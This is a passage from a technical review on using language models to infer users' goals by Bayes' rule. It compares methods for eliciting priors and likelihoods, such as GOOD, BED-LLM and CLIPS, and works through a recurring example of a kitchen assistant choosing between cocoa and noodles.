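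Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* and showed how it distorts multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A model puts much of its probability on "bathtub", a correct answer that is not listed, which leaves less for "whirlpool bath". Scoring answers by the probability of their exact wording therefore favours those with few paraphrases.

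According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the competition cannot change which listed string ranks first if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed ones. In the kitchen example, the unlisted strings have a total probability of 0.50 and the gap is 0.10, so the competition could change which one ranks first. Goals written as free sentences will rarely meet the condition, because people can phrase them in so many ways.

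Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each answer's probability by the probability it has after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is". A rare phrase like "whirlpool bath" then no longer suffers for being rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense and from 33.2% to 58.0% on one of elementary science. But it doesn't help a designer who needs a prior. By Bayes' rule,

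$$\frac{P(g \mid x)}{P(g)} = \frac{P(x \mid g)}{P(x)},$$

so the corrected score measures how strongly the context $x$ supports the goal. Dividing by $P(g)$ removes the effect of a rare phrase, but it also removes the fact that a goal is rare, which is exactly what a prior should contain.

Adding up the probabilities of the phrasings keeps that information, but comparing 20 phrasings in pairs takes 190 judgments, usually by another language model, and no sample contains every phrasing. Some descriptions also overlap without being synonyms. For example, "a hot drink" includes cocoa, so the designer can't merge the two or treat them as mutually exclusive.

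It helps to define goals by their results. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), whose system *BED-LLM* chooses which questions to ask a user, give the example of someone who wants a piece of code. They suggest treating the program's output as the unknown, rather than its text, because many programs do the same thing. Similarly, in Ma and colleagues' game, a goal stands for the set of outcomes that would satisfy it, so two sentences express the same goal if the same shopping baskets satisfy both. This works for groceries but is harder to apply to "something cosy". It also depends on which baskets the designer considers. For example, "cocoa" and "cocoa with oat milk" can seem like the same goal if the designer hasn't considered a visitor who is allergic to dairy.

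### Overconfident proposals

Choudhury and colleagues tested their system on 20 Questions, in which the model asks questions to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing. After two answers in a celebrity game, they drew 200 independent guesses from the model. Most were one of a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh, although the prompt told the model to choose randomly, to think of a diverse pool first and to avoid the most famous people. The researchers describe the model's own distribution over hypotheses as heavily overconfident on a few of them, even with careful prompting and a high temperature.

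"Overconfident" here means relative to the game's list of 100 celebrities, which deliberately includes obscure ones. Real players may well think of van Gogh more often than of most painters, though we can't tell how often from the 200 guesses. Still, a model that can barely produce the less famous names will do badly when a player picks one.

They therefore built a different distribution. The model generates a list of candidates in one go, at temperature 1.3 and with instructions to vary them, so each new name depends on the names already written. A filter then removes any candidate under which the model gives an observed answer a probability below 0.2. Candidates from the previous turn stay if they fit the latest answer, and the process repeats up to three times to reach about 15 candidates. Finally, the system removes duplicates and gives every remaining candidate the same probability.

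With this distribution, GPT-4o identified 93% of the animals and 86% of the celebrities. With the model's own distribution, it identified 25% and 52%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equal weights, because the second version also lacked the filter. The filter clearly matters, since in one game GPT-4o-mini proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis after learning that the person was male.

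Equal weights discard the model's information about how common each goal is. In the kitchen example, a uniform prior would raise the probability of cocoa after "I'd like something sweet" from 0.81 to 0.91, because it ignores that most visitors at noon want noodles. The cutoff at 0.2 also discards most of the strength of the evidence. A candidate that gives each of three observed answers a probability of 0.95 explains them about 55 times as well as one that gives each 0.25, yet both pass the filter and get the same weight. These losses do little harm in a game with clear answers and a deliberately mixed set of targets, but they would probably do more when inferring people's tastes.

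A uniform prior isn't neutral either, because it favors goals that appear in the list under several wordings. If a list contains "cocoa", "hot cocoa", "a mug of cocoa" and "noodles", equal weights give cocoa a total probability of 0.75. Duplicates are easy to remove when the hypotheses are celebrities' names. They are harder to remove in a second experiment on film preferences, where each hypothesis was a paragraph about someone's taste, because two differently worded paragraphs can describe nearly the same person.

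*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Tan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) preserves the prior by keeping it separate from the proposals. Its program infers which word someone is spelling as they stack lettered blocks. It proposes words that complete the letters stacked so far, then multiplies each proposal's weight by $P(g)/Q(g)$, where $P(g)$ is the goal's prior probability and $Q(g)$ is the probability of proposing it. Suppose a model proposes cocoa 90 times and noodles 10 times, though their priors are 0.3 and 0.7. Each cocoa proposal gets a weight of 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and each noodles proposal gets 0.7/0.1 = 7, so the total weights are 30 and 70, in proportion to the priors.

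The correction requires a $P$ that doesn't come from the proposals. Tan and colleagues based theirs on a table of word frequencies, and no such table exists for open-ended goals. Choudhury and colleagues considered a similar reweighting and decided not to rely on the model's internal probabilities. The correction also can't recover a goal that the model never proposes, because it only reweights the proposals.

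### Goals missing from the list

Rescaling over a short list gives every unlisted goal a probability of zero. No later evidence can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior. Suppose 27% of visitors want cocoa, 63% noodles and 10% an orange, and the assistant lists only the first two. Rescaling gives cocoa a probability of 0.3 and noodles 0.7. If a visitor then says, "I'd like something refreshing," the probability of an orange stays at zero.

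| Goal | Likelihood | Posterior, full list | Posterior, short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| cocoa | 0.0002 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| noodles | 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| orange | 0.02 | 0.94 | – |

With the short list, the assistant appears to face an ordinary choice between cocoa and noodles. Five more remarks that each fit cocoa twice as well as noodles would raise cocoa to 0.96, even if all five fit an orange, which is not on the list, far better. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) argues, about robots that learn from people, that uncertainty over the listed goals concerns which of them is right, not whether any of them is. It proposes that the robot also estimate how well its hypotheses explain the person's behaviour.

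For an utterance, that estimate needs a baseline, because the exact words have a tiny probability under any goal. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of GOOD, which uses an "unspecified goal" as the baseline. The system asks the language model to role-play a person with each listed goal, and a person with no stated goal, and computes the probability of the user's words in each case. If the words are most probable with no stated goal, the system proposes new goals and repeats the inference. If they are still most probable with no stated goal, it takes no action that turn.

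Ideally, a person with no stated goal represents the average visitor. The baseline for the remark about something refreshing would then be about 0.002, the average of the three likelihoods weighted by how common each goal is. That is ten times the likelihood under cocoa, so the system would detect that something is missing.

The method works less well when the missing goal is rare. If only one visitor in a thousand wants an orange, the baseline falls to about 0.00015, below the 0.0002 for cocoa, and the system proposes nothing, even though the remark is a hundred times as probable from someone who wants an orange as from someone who wants cocoa. The system can also miss a goal that is close to a listed one. A shopper who needs a gluten-free chocolate cake may ask for "a chocolate cake", which fits the listed goal "chocolate cake" perfectly. It can also wrongly detect a missing goal when someone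 says "Hello, can you help me?", because that remark may be more probable from a person with no stated goal than from one whom the prompt describes as wanting noodles. When the system does detect a missing goal, the same language model has to propose it.

The published test of the unspecified goal measures only false alarms, because the right answer was always on the list. It couldn't show whether the unspecified goal can be used to detect that the right answer is missing. Ma and colleagues took questions with five possible answers and wrote four rephrasings of each answer, for a list of 20 goals. Adding the unspecified goal reduced accuracy from 94.4% to 93.2% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and from 88.3% to 86.4% with a 70-billion-parameter one.

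The later version of GOOD drops the device and proposes new goals every round. In its test on 30 questions, a method that compares goals in pairs chose correctly every time when the list of candidates contained the right answer. When the model had to generate ten candidates itself, which might not include the right answer, accuracy fell to 33%. Missing answers probably explain part of the fall, but the questions are also hard without the options, since a model that answered them directly got only 37%.

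### Recovering a prior from a model's answers

Psychologists face a similar problem with people, who usually can't report their priors accurately. One of their methods, iterated learning, infers the prior from a chain of guesses. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, they gave the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, asked again, and repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains.

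If the model's guesses are draws from its posterior, the chain settles into its prior. Write $h$ for a lifespan and $d$ for an age. Suppose the current $h$ is already a draw from the prior. The next age then has the distribution $P(d) = \sum_h P(d \mid h)P(h)$, and the next guess has the distribution

$$\sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h'),$$

which is the prior again. Chains that start elsewhere move towards it. The argument also requires the model to assume the same rule for drawing ages as the researchers use.

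GPT-4's priors for lifespans, film revenues, cake baking times and several other quantities resembled those from earlier experiments with people. Zhu and Griffiths had to judge much of this by eye because they had some of the human results only as graphs. They also checked whether the recovered priors predicted GPT-4's other judgments about causes. For causes that produced an effect, the predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a flat prior. For causes that prevented an effect, the correlations were 0.79 with the recovered priors and 0.72 with a flat prior.

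When GPT-4 saw the outcomes of ten coin flips and predicted the next hundred, its apparent prior was, oddly, that coins land almost always heads or almost always tails. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) showed that a chain can produce this pattern even if the model has no such prior. Suppose the model repeats the share of heads it saw, so seven heads in ten becomes a prediction of 70%. The next ten flips, drawn at that rate, may contain six or eight heads, which changes the next prediction to 60% or 80%. The share keeps changing until the chain reaches zero or ten heads, where it stays. A chain that starts at seven heads ends at ten with probability 0.7.

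Cui and Yu tested for such a false prior by varying the chain's starting value, which shouldn't affect a true prior. On coins, GPT-4o-mini failed this test, while two Claude models and Llama 3.1 70B passed, and the Claude models' priors centred on a fair coin. All the models passed on lifespans. A designer could run a similar chain on goals, alternately asking the model for a goal given an utterance and an utterance given the goal. But this would work only if the model sampled its goals from a posterior, and a model that returns the same option in 94% of calls may not.

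Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, avoid sampling by working from token probabilities. For a prompt $x_i$ with $K$ possible answers, they write

$$\log\frac{P(k \mid x_i)}{P(K \mid x_i)} = u_k + \delta_{i,k} + \text{noise},$$

where $u_k$ is the prior log-odds of answer $k$ against answer $K$, and $\delta_{i,k}$ is the evidence in the prompt. This is Bayes' rule in its log-odds form. They tried it on random strings of letters, telling the models that each letter had moved some number of places along the alphabet and asking for the number. Random strings favour no answer, so $\delta$ is zero and an unbiased model would treat all 26 shifts alike. The small Gemma and Llama models they tested had clear preferences, which differed from model to model.

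Cheng and colleagues present the recovered prior as a summary of the model's behaviour, not as something the model stores. To apply the method to goals, a designer would need to know how much evidence each prompt contains, because only the sum of $u$ and $\delta$ can be recovered from the token probabilities. Any error in the estimated evidence causes an equal and opposite error in the prior. Even "it is nearly lunchtime" favours noodles by some amount that the designer would have to estimate.

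### Whose prior it is

Each of these methods recovers the prior of one particular model. In Huang and colleagues' study of air travel, each model gave fairly stable distributions when asked repeatedly, but different models gave different ones. On the study's 0-to-1 scale of difference, switching between sizes of Llama changed the distribution by 0.36 to 0.50. Changing the prompt, for example by describing a different traveller, shifted it by only 0.13 to 0.33. Two sizes of Llama agreed on the five most likely destinations in fewer than 13% of cases, so they can't both match the travelling public. The study also cites Santurkar and colleagues, who found that models' opinions differed substantially from those of American demographic groups, even when the prompt specified which group to represent.

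Models may also differ from people in how much their priors vary. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the probabilities people and models gave that the pilot in a short scenario was a man rather than a woman. People averaged 78%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. GPT-4o averaged 87%, with a standard deviation of 6, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 93%, with a standard deviation under 4. The models' higher averages may be closer to the real share of men among pilots, so they aren't necessarily errors. Repeated calls to one model are not a sample of different individuals, but an assistant that treats their narrow spread as the range of human opinion will underestimate how often users' views fall outside it.

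Even a prior that matches the population exactly works better for some users than for others. One of the simulated shoppers in Ma and colleagues' tests chooses dinner by tarot readings and symbolic meaning, and an accurate prior would give that goal very little probability. Suppose it gets 0.01, and each remark the shopper makes is ten times as probable under the true goal as under the others. The goal's probability reaches 0.09 after one remark, 0.50 after two and 0.91 after three. A more typical goal that starts at 0.3 reaches 0.81 after one remark. A uniform prior over 15 candidates would put either goal at 0.42 after one remark and 0.88 after two, so it would identify the unusual goal sooner, provided that goal was on the list, and the typical one later.

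## The language model as a likelihood: what a person with this goal would say

The likelihood seems to suit a language model better than the prior does, because the evidence is text. To estimate how likely someone who wants cocoa is to say "I'd like something sweet", a designer can tell the model to play that person and read off the probability it assigns to those words. The result depends on how the designer uses these probabilities and how closely the simulated person resembles a real one.

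### Role-playing each goal

The first version of GOOD, the system for open-ended dialogue by Ma and colleagues, estimates how likely a person with each goal on its list would be to give the answer they gave. After the assistant asks a question and the person answers, the system writes one prompt per goal. Each prompt states that the model is answering a robot's questions to help the robot find the true goal, and includes the goal, the transcript, and the latest question. The system puts the person's real answer where the model's reply would go, so the model scores the answer's tokens without generating any text. The system then adds up these scores for each goal and compares the totals.

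The scores have to be log-probabilities. Ma and colleagues describe a sum of logits, which they then treat as a log-likelihood, but the two differ by a term that changes with the prompt:

$$\log P(v) = z(v) - \log \sum_{v'} \exp z(v').$$

If naming a different goal raised every logit by 1, the probabilities would stay the same, but the sum of logits over a 50-token answer would rise by 50.

Write $\pi(u,g)$ for the probability that the model gives to the utterance $u$ while it plays a person with goal $g$. This is already an estimate of the likelihood. The paper, however, defines $P(u \mid g)$ as

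$$s(u,g) = \frac{\pi(u,g)}{\sum_{g'} \pi(u,g')},$$

where the sum runs over the goals on the list. In the kitchen example, the likelihoods of 0.02 for cocoa and 0.002 for noodles become 0.91 and 0.09. The posterior stays the same, because the denominator is identical for every goal and cancels in Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{s(u,g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} s(u,g')\,P(g')} = \frac{\pi(u,g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} \pi(u,g')\,P(g')}.$$

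With the priors of 0.3 and 0.7, cocoa still comes out at 0.81.

But $s$ is the posterior for someone who starts with equal priors, not a likelihood. For a fixed goal, the likelihoods of all the things a person might say must sum to 1. A cocoa-drinker and a noodle-eater are about equally likely to say "Good morning", so $s$ gives that greeting 0.5 under cocoa. It gives "I'd like something sweet" 0.91, so the values for these two utterances alone sum to 1.41.

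The difference matters when a designer uses $s$ for something other than comparing the goals on one list. An utterance that is a hundred times less probable under both goals gets the same 0.91 and 0.09, so $s$ doesn't indicate that neither goal explains it. GOOD addresses this by adding an "unspecified goal" to the list. The cancellation also fails if the list changes and the system keeps old scores. Suppose it stores 0.91 for cocoa and later adds an orange, with a likelihood of 0.01 for the same remark. Dividing by the new total of 0.032 gives the orange 0.31, about a third of cocoa's score, although its likelihood is half of cocoa's. GOOD avoids this by rescoring the whole list after each change.

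### What the first tests measured

The smaller Llama 3 model was 94.4% accurate on rephrased multiple-choice answers, but this task is easier than inferring a goal from a hint. The "utterance" was the correct answer itself, and the system succeeded if, of all the rephrasings, one of that answer's own made its exact words most probable. This mainly tests whether a model recognises paraphrases, and the larger model did worse on it.

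Ma and colleagues also tested the whole system with ten simulated grocery shoppers and five simulated owners of a household robot. They compared it with two reduced versions. One had no list of goals and chose its actions from the conversation alone. The other kept the list but asked a language model to name the most and least likely goals instead of computing likelihoods. Over five trials, the full system scored higher than both versions in both settings. A language model did the scoring. It also rated the goal lists for reasonableness, giving them 97.2% of the maximum in shopping and 95.8% in the robot tasks. Its ratings for the goals that the system removed were 99.1% and 93.2%.

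The comparison with the second reduced version is the best evidence here that computing likelihoods helps. But GPT-4o-mini played each shopper from a written profile, and Llama 3 supplied the likelihoods by playing people with written goals. The method should do well in this test because the shoppers were also language models playing roles.

### Pairwise judgments and win rates

The later version of GOOD gives a language model the dialogue and two candidate sets of goals and prompts it to pick the more likely set, whereas the earlier version scored the person's words. This is a judgment about the posterior, since the answer already reflects how common each goal is. Multiplying it by a prior would count the prior twice.

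Ma and colleagues run the judgments as a tournament. The likelier set gets two points on its win score, and the other gets two on its loss score. In a tie, both sets gain a win if the model finds them equally likely, and both gain a loss if it finds them equally unlikely. The system adds 1 to each score, calls the results $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and treats the set's "true" win rate as an unknown number with a Beta distribution, the usual Bayesian model for a success rate:

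$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

A set counts as certain enough to act on if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. Three straight wins are enough because they give $\alpha = 7$ and $\beta = 1$, with a mean of 0.875 and a variance of 0.012. If each win earned one point, it would take five wins.

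A goal's win rate is different from the probability that the goal is true. In a full tournament of 20 goals without ties, the win rates add up to 10, while the probabilities of 20 mutually exclusive goals can add up to at most 1. A win also shows only which goal is more likely, not by how much. A consistent judge picks cocoa over noodles every time, whether cocoa's probability is 51% or 99%.

The mean also depends on the weakest candidates. Suppose noodles have a probability of 0.6, cocoa has 0.3, and 18 far-fetched goals share the remaining 0.1. Cocoa loses to noodles and beats everything else, so its mean is 37/40, or 0.925, and its variance is 0.002. It passes both thresholds although it is probably not what the person wants. GOOD samples only 30% of the possible pairs, so cocoa would usually not be compared with noodles at all. The variance doesn't correct this, because it measures uncertainty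 about the win rate and shrinks as the system runs more comparisons, even if the person has said nothing new.

Pairwise judgments could produce a posterior if each one returned odds. If cocoa is half as probable as noodles and ten times as probable as soup, the three probabilities must be 0.32, 0.65 and 0.03. A judgment that identifies only the more probable goal in each pair leaves out the sizes of these ratios.

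The tournament ranked goals well, choosing correctly on all 30 questions that listed the right answer. Asking GPT-5.4-mini directly for the most likely goal gave 58.9%, and asking it for a full distribution gave 61.1%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.3% and 55.6% with the same two methods. The tournament makes many more model calls, so part of its advantage may come from the extra computation. None of these tests measures whether goals with a mean of 0.85 are true 85% of the time.

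Ma and colleagues also compared the tournament on complete tasks with a simpler variant that asks a model for the most likely set of goals. At least one of the two matched or beat systems without goal tracking in shopping, robotics and two kinds of coding, at a somewhat higher cost per round. The results support keeping an explicit list of goals, but they provide much less evidence about whether the numbers attached to the goals are useful. A language model again did most of the scoring, though its scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.99 on a subset of the shopping tasks and 0.85 on a subset of the robot tasks.

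### Small differences over long messages

A designer who goes back to scoring the person's words faces a problem with length. Suppose the cocoa prompt makes each token of a message slightly more probable than the noodles prompt does, by 0.1 nats. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so each token is about 10% more probable.) Over 50 tokens the gap grows to 5 nats, and the odds for cocoa are

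$$e^{0.1 \times 50} = e^5 \approx 148 \text{ to } 1.$$

From equal priors, this puts cocoa at 0.993.

That would be right if all 5 nats were evidence about the drink, but most of the gap may come from style. A prompt about a mug of cocoa with marshmallows might lead the model to expect a chatty speaker, and then any chatty message favours cocoa, even one about the weather. If 4 of the 5 nats come from style, the content favours cocoa by only 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73. Style could be real evidence if cocoa-drinkers were in fact chattier, but the model may just be responding to how the designer worded the goal.

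Random errors do much less harm than errors that always go in the same direction, which add up in proportion to the length of the text. If the error on each token were independent, with a typical size of 0.1 nats and no preferred direction, the total over 50 tokens would typically be about 0.7 nats, or a factor of 2 in the likelihood.

One common remedy is to divide the total log-probability by the number of tokens, which brings the gap back to 0.1 nats and the odds to 1.1 to 1. But this also weakens real evidence, and weakens it more in longer utterances. In the kitchen example, "I'd like something sweet" has four tokens, so its tenfold support for cocoa becomes the fourth root of 10, or 1.8. The posterior for cocoa drops from 0.81 to 0.43, and the assistant makes noodles instead. If the person added 36 tokens of small talk to the same request, the support would fall to 1.06.

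Dividing by the probability of the message under no stated goal doesn't work either, because that number is the same for every goal and cancels. A designer could instead score irrelevant remarks under each goal and use the differences to estimate the effect of style. Another option is to multiply every log-likelihood by one fixed factor below 1. This lowers the update slope, the change in log-odds per unit of warranted change, without penalising small talk. But it weakens good evidence along with bad, and choosing the factor requires conversations whose goals are already known. The first version of GOOD sums the scores without adjustment.

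Tests with simulated users can misrepresent the size of the problem. *AutoSim* (2026) compares real users of conversational search with a language model told to act as a user. The model wrote 37.5 words per message, while the real users wrote 12.8. At four tokens for every three words, the messages are about 50 and 17 tokens long. A gap of 0.1 nats per token would therefore produce odds of 148 to 1 for the simulated message but only 5.5 to 1 for the real one.

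### Repeated and dependent remarks

A conversation contains several remarks, and the likelihood of the whole follows from the chain rule:

$$\log P(u_1,\dots,u_T \mid g) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(u_t \mid g, u_1,\dots,u_{t-1}).$$

Each remark needs a score that takes the earlier remarks into account, and the sum must include each score exactly once.

If the system scores each remark without the transcript, a person who says "I'd like something sweet" twice seems to provide a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1, and the probability of cocoa rises to 0.98. With the transcript in the prompt, the repetition should add little, and so should a remark that follows from earlier ones. For example, if someone asks for something sweet and then agrees that they don't want anything salty, the second remark adds almost nothing, but the model has to recognise the connection without any repeated words.

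Another mistake is to rescore the whole transcript every round and multiply the result into the previous posterior. After three rounds, this counts the first remark three times, so its likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 becomes 1,000 to 1.

GOOD's prompt includes the transcript and has the language model score only the latest answer, which avoids both errors. But the pseudocode that Ma and colleagues published gives the update step only the goals, the latest question and answer, and the transcript, not the probabilities from the previous round, so it would lose evidence if run exactly as written. For example, a person might say "I'd like something sweet", which favours cocoa by 10 to 1, and then answer the next question with "Yes, please", which fits both goals equally well. The odds should stay at 10 to 1, but a score based only on "Yes, please" would reset them to even.

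### How the simulated person differs from real people

Even when the arithmetic is correct, the likelihood describes what a speaker imagined by the model would say, which can differ from what real people say. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 49.0% of the turns GPT-4o wrote as a customer were polite, compared with 15.3% for people. Another simulator, UserLM-8b, averaged 4.8 identifiers per turn, such as names and order numbers, while people averaged 2.6. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

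Expecting people to be more polite than they are may do no harm, because if the model finds a curt message equally improbable under every goal, the improbability cancels. Expecting too much detail is more dangerous, because the model then gives too much weight to what people leave out. Suppose half of the shoppers who need a gluten-free cake don't mention it in their first message, but the model expects only one in twenty to leave it out. A request for just "a chocolate cake" is then evidence of 2 to 1 against needing gluten-free flour, but the assistant treats it as 20 to 1.

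Better prompts may not fix this. *AutoSim* found that changing the model's weights closed a gap in behaviour that prompting could not close, and GOOD relies entirely on prompting.

People's choices are also evidence about their goals, but a language model can predict choices that are more rational than the ones people make. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five models to predict how people choose between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. They had records of real choices for 9,831 such problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real choices at 0.61.

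A likelihood that assumes people are more rational than they are leads to overconfident inferences from a single choice. Suppose a shopper picks the cake they prefer 80% of the time and otherwise grabs the wrong box or changes their mind. Starting from even odds, if they take lemon over vanilla, the odds that they prefer lemon are 4 to 1. A model that assumes they pick the preferred cake 98% of the time puts the odds at 49 to 1, so if they took lemon by mistake, it assigns 98% probability to the wrong preference.

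Human observers make a similar error. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave models 47 choices that somebody had made among groups of sweets. For each pair of choices, the models had to say which showed a stronger liking for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and people's ranking correlated with a rational model's at 0.98. A panel of human observers used as the answer key may therefore approve inferences that attribute too much rationality to the user.

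The result doesn't transfer directly to GOOD's first version. The high correlation with expected value appeared when the models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with expected value at 0.28 and with people's choices at 0.48, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities in the gambles. A system that reads token probabilities for a fixed utterance doesn't let the model reason first, so its errors may be noisier and lean less consistently toward rational choice.

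Tests of newer models mostly examine the models' own choices, which is a less direct test of how they predict people. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave risky choices to 20 models and a matched group of people. Reasoning models came close to maximising expected payoff, while conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a main cause of this difference. Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences but often rational ones on tasks about beliefs, so models do not become more rational in every respect as they improve.

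A model can also make human-like choices while weighing the options differently from people. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), 12 models chose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. All of them, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the premium version more often when the prompt included a cue that the purchase was a treat or an upgrade, as people do. In people, such cues also make quality matter more and price matter less. Among the ten models with available token probabilities, only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes. An assistant that sees someone buy premium jam as a treat needs to know how that person weighs quality and price in each setting to judge what they would pay for everyday bread.

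### Planning models as the likelihood

An alternative is to write down explicitly how a person with a given goal would act, and to leave the language model only the wording. CLIPS, the system that Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) describe in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, works this way. For each possible goal, a planning program estimates the cost $Q(a)$ of reaching the goal if the next action is $a$. The likelihood of an action is then

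$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{\exp(-\beta\,Q(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(-\beta\,Q(a'))},$$

where $\beta$ sets how rational the person is. If one route costs 4 steps and another 6, a person with $\beta = 1$ takes the shorter one 88% of the time, and a person with $\beta = 0.25$ takes it 62% of the time. The assumption that a language model makes implicitly thus becomes a number that the designer can inspect and change. CLIPS spreads its belief over several values.

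For speech, the program runs the plan forward, picks a few important actions and turns them into a formal command $c$, such as handing over the red key. A language model sees examples of commands paired with ordinary requests and supplies the probability of the person's words given the command. The likelihood sums over the commands that fit the plan:

$$P(u \mid \text{plan}) = \sum_c P(u \mid c)\,P(c \mid \text{plan}).$$

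The prompt contains the command but not the goal, so the wording of a goal description can't affect the score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used older base models, which have no preference training, because these models' probabilities were more spread out.

CLIPS also leaves out the assistant's own actions, even though they look like evidence. If it included them, an assistant that had stood still so far might infer that the person has a goal that needs no help.

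The main test was a puzzle in which a person wants one of four gems behind locked doors and may ask the assistant for keys. In one case, the person asks for a red key when there are three, and the direction they are walking shows which one they need. Over 30 problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. Human judges gave it 0.67, and GPT-4V, which saw the final picture and the request, gave it 0.29, barely above the 0.25 of a blind guess. CLIPS reached 0.55 using only the person's words and 0.31 using only their actions. In a simulated household with 6 to 12 possible tasks, the full system reached 0.63. GPT-4V is an old model, so its score is weak evidence of what a current one could do. The comparison of words, actions and both is more lasting evidence, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

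CLIPS checks every goal on a fixed list, which becomes impossible when the list is very long. Tan and colleagues address this in their word-spelling task by applying the planner only to proposed words. Suppose someone stacks "i" on "nk", which brings "pink" to mind, and then puts "t" on top of "p". The letters still suggest "pink", but that move would be a wasteful step towards spelling it, so the planner gives the action a low likelihood and "pink" drops out of the candidates.

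In 16 scenarios, the goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possible words. The program's probabilities overlapped with people's guesses by 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact inference over all the words scored 0.31, and the proposals without the planner scored 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the human group overlapped by 0.44, so the program missed part of how people guess. It was closest to people when it kept only two hypotheses at a time. On average, it gave the true word a probability of only 0.15 to 0.18. Exact inference was about as accurate, so most of the remaining uncertainty came from the task.

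A planner can also leave out evidence that people use. Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, found that observers of a box-pushing puzzle considered how long a player paused before a move, especially when the move itself revealed little. The pauses were informative because players averaged 2.8 seconds at the key step towards an easy goal and 7.8 seconds towards a harder one. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their model a separate likelihood for thinking time.

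All these planners need a formal description of the world, the available actions, and the states that satisfy each goal. Writing one is feasible for gems, keys and lettered blocks, and the shopper's "no dairy" could become a rule about the contents of a basket. But nobody has written down which states would make a dinner feel "cosy", so a planner cannot compute the cost of reaching them.

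## Whether prior, likelihood and posterior agree

When no planner can supply the likelihood, a designer can compute the posterior from a language model's own prior and likelihood, or ask the model for the posterior directly. The two results would match if the model were Bayesian, but they often differ, and the designer then has to decide which one to use.

### Two orders of asking

Suppose the kitchen assistant asks, "Sweet or savoury?" The joint distribution gives the probability of each combination of goal $g$ and answer $a$, and probability theory allows the designer to build it in either order:

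$$P(g)\,P(a \mid g) = P(a)\,P(g \mid a).$$

For the left side, the designer asks the model how probable each goal is, then how probable each answer is from a person with that goal. Suppose the model gives cocoa a probability of 0.3, and gives the answer "sweet" 0.9 if the person wants cocoa and 0.1 if they want noodles. For the right side, the designer asks how probable each answer is, then how probable each goal is after that answer. Suppose the model gives "sweet" 0.5, and gives cocoa 0.7 after "sweet" and 0.1 after "savoury".

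| Combination | Goal first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| cocoa, "sweet" | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| cocoa, "savoury" | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| noodles, "sweet" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| noodles, "savoury" | 0.63 | 0.45 |

If the visitor answers "sweet", cocoa has a probability of 0.79 in the first column and 0.70 in the second. Before the visitor answers, its probabilities are 0.30 and 0.40.

Choudhury and colleagues, who built the question-asking system BED-LLM, express the problem as an inequality. With $q$ for the question and square brackets around whatever the designer has put in the prompt, in general

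$$P_{\text{LM}}(g)\,P_{\text{LM}}(a;[g,q]) \neq P_{\text{LM}}(a;q)\,P_{\text{LM}}(g;[q,a]).$$

They write a semicolon instead of the usual vertical bar because a model's distribution after reading something need not be a conditional probability from any joint distribution. The chain rule keeps the probabilities consistent within one text, read from left to right. But naming the goal first and naming the answer first produce different texts, and nothing in ordinary training forces the product of the probabilities in one to equal the product in the other.

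### Choosing an order

Choudhury and colleagues call the left side the prior–likelihood pairing and the right side the data–estimation pairing. Their argument for choosing between them starts from what BED-LLM needs from each factor to measure uncertainty. It only has to draw samples from the first factor in either pairing, which language models do fairly well even when the possibilities are complex. For the second factor, it needs a probability for every possibility, including the unlikely ones. Those probabilities become much harder to get as the space of possibilities grows, and over a complex space they usually measure the model's uncertainty poorly.

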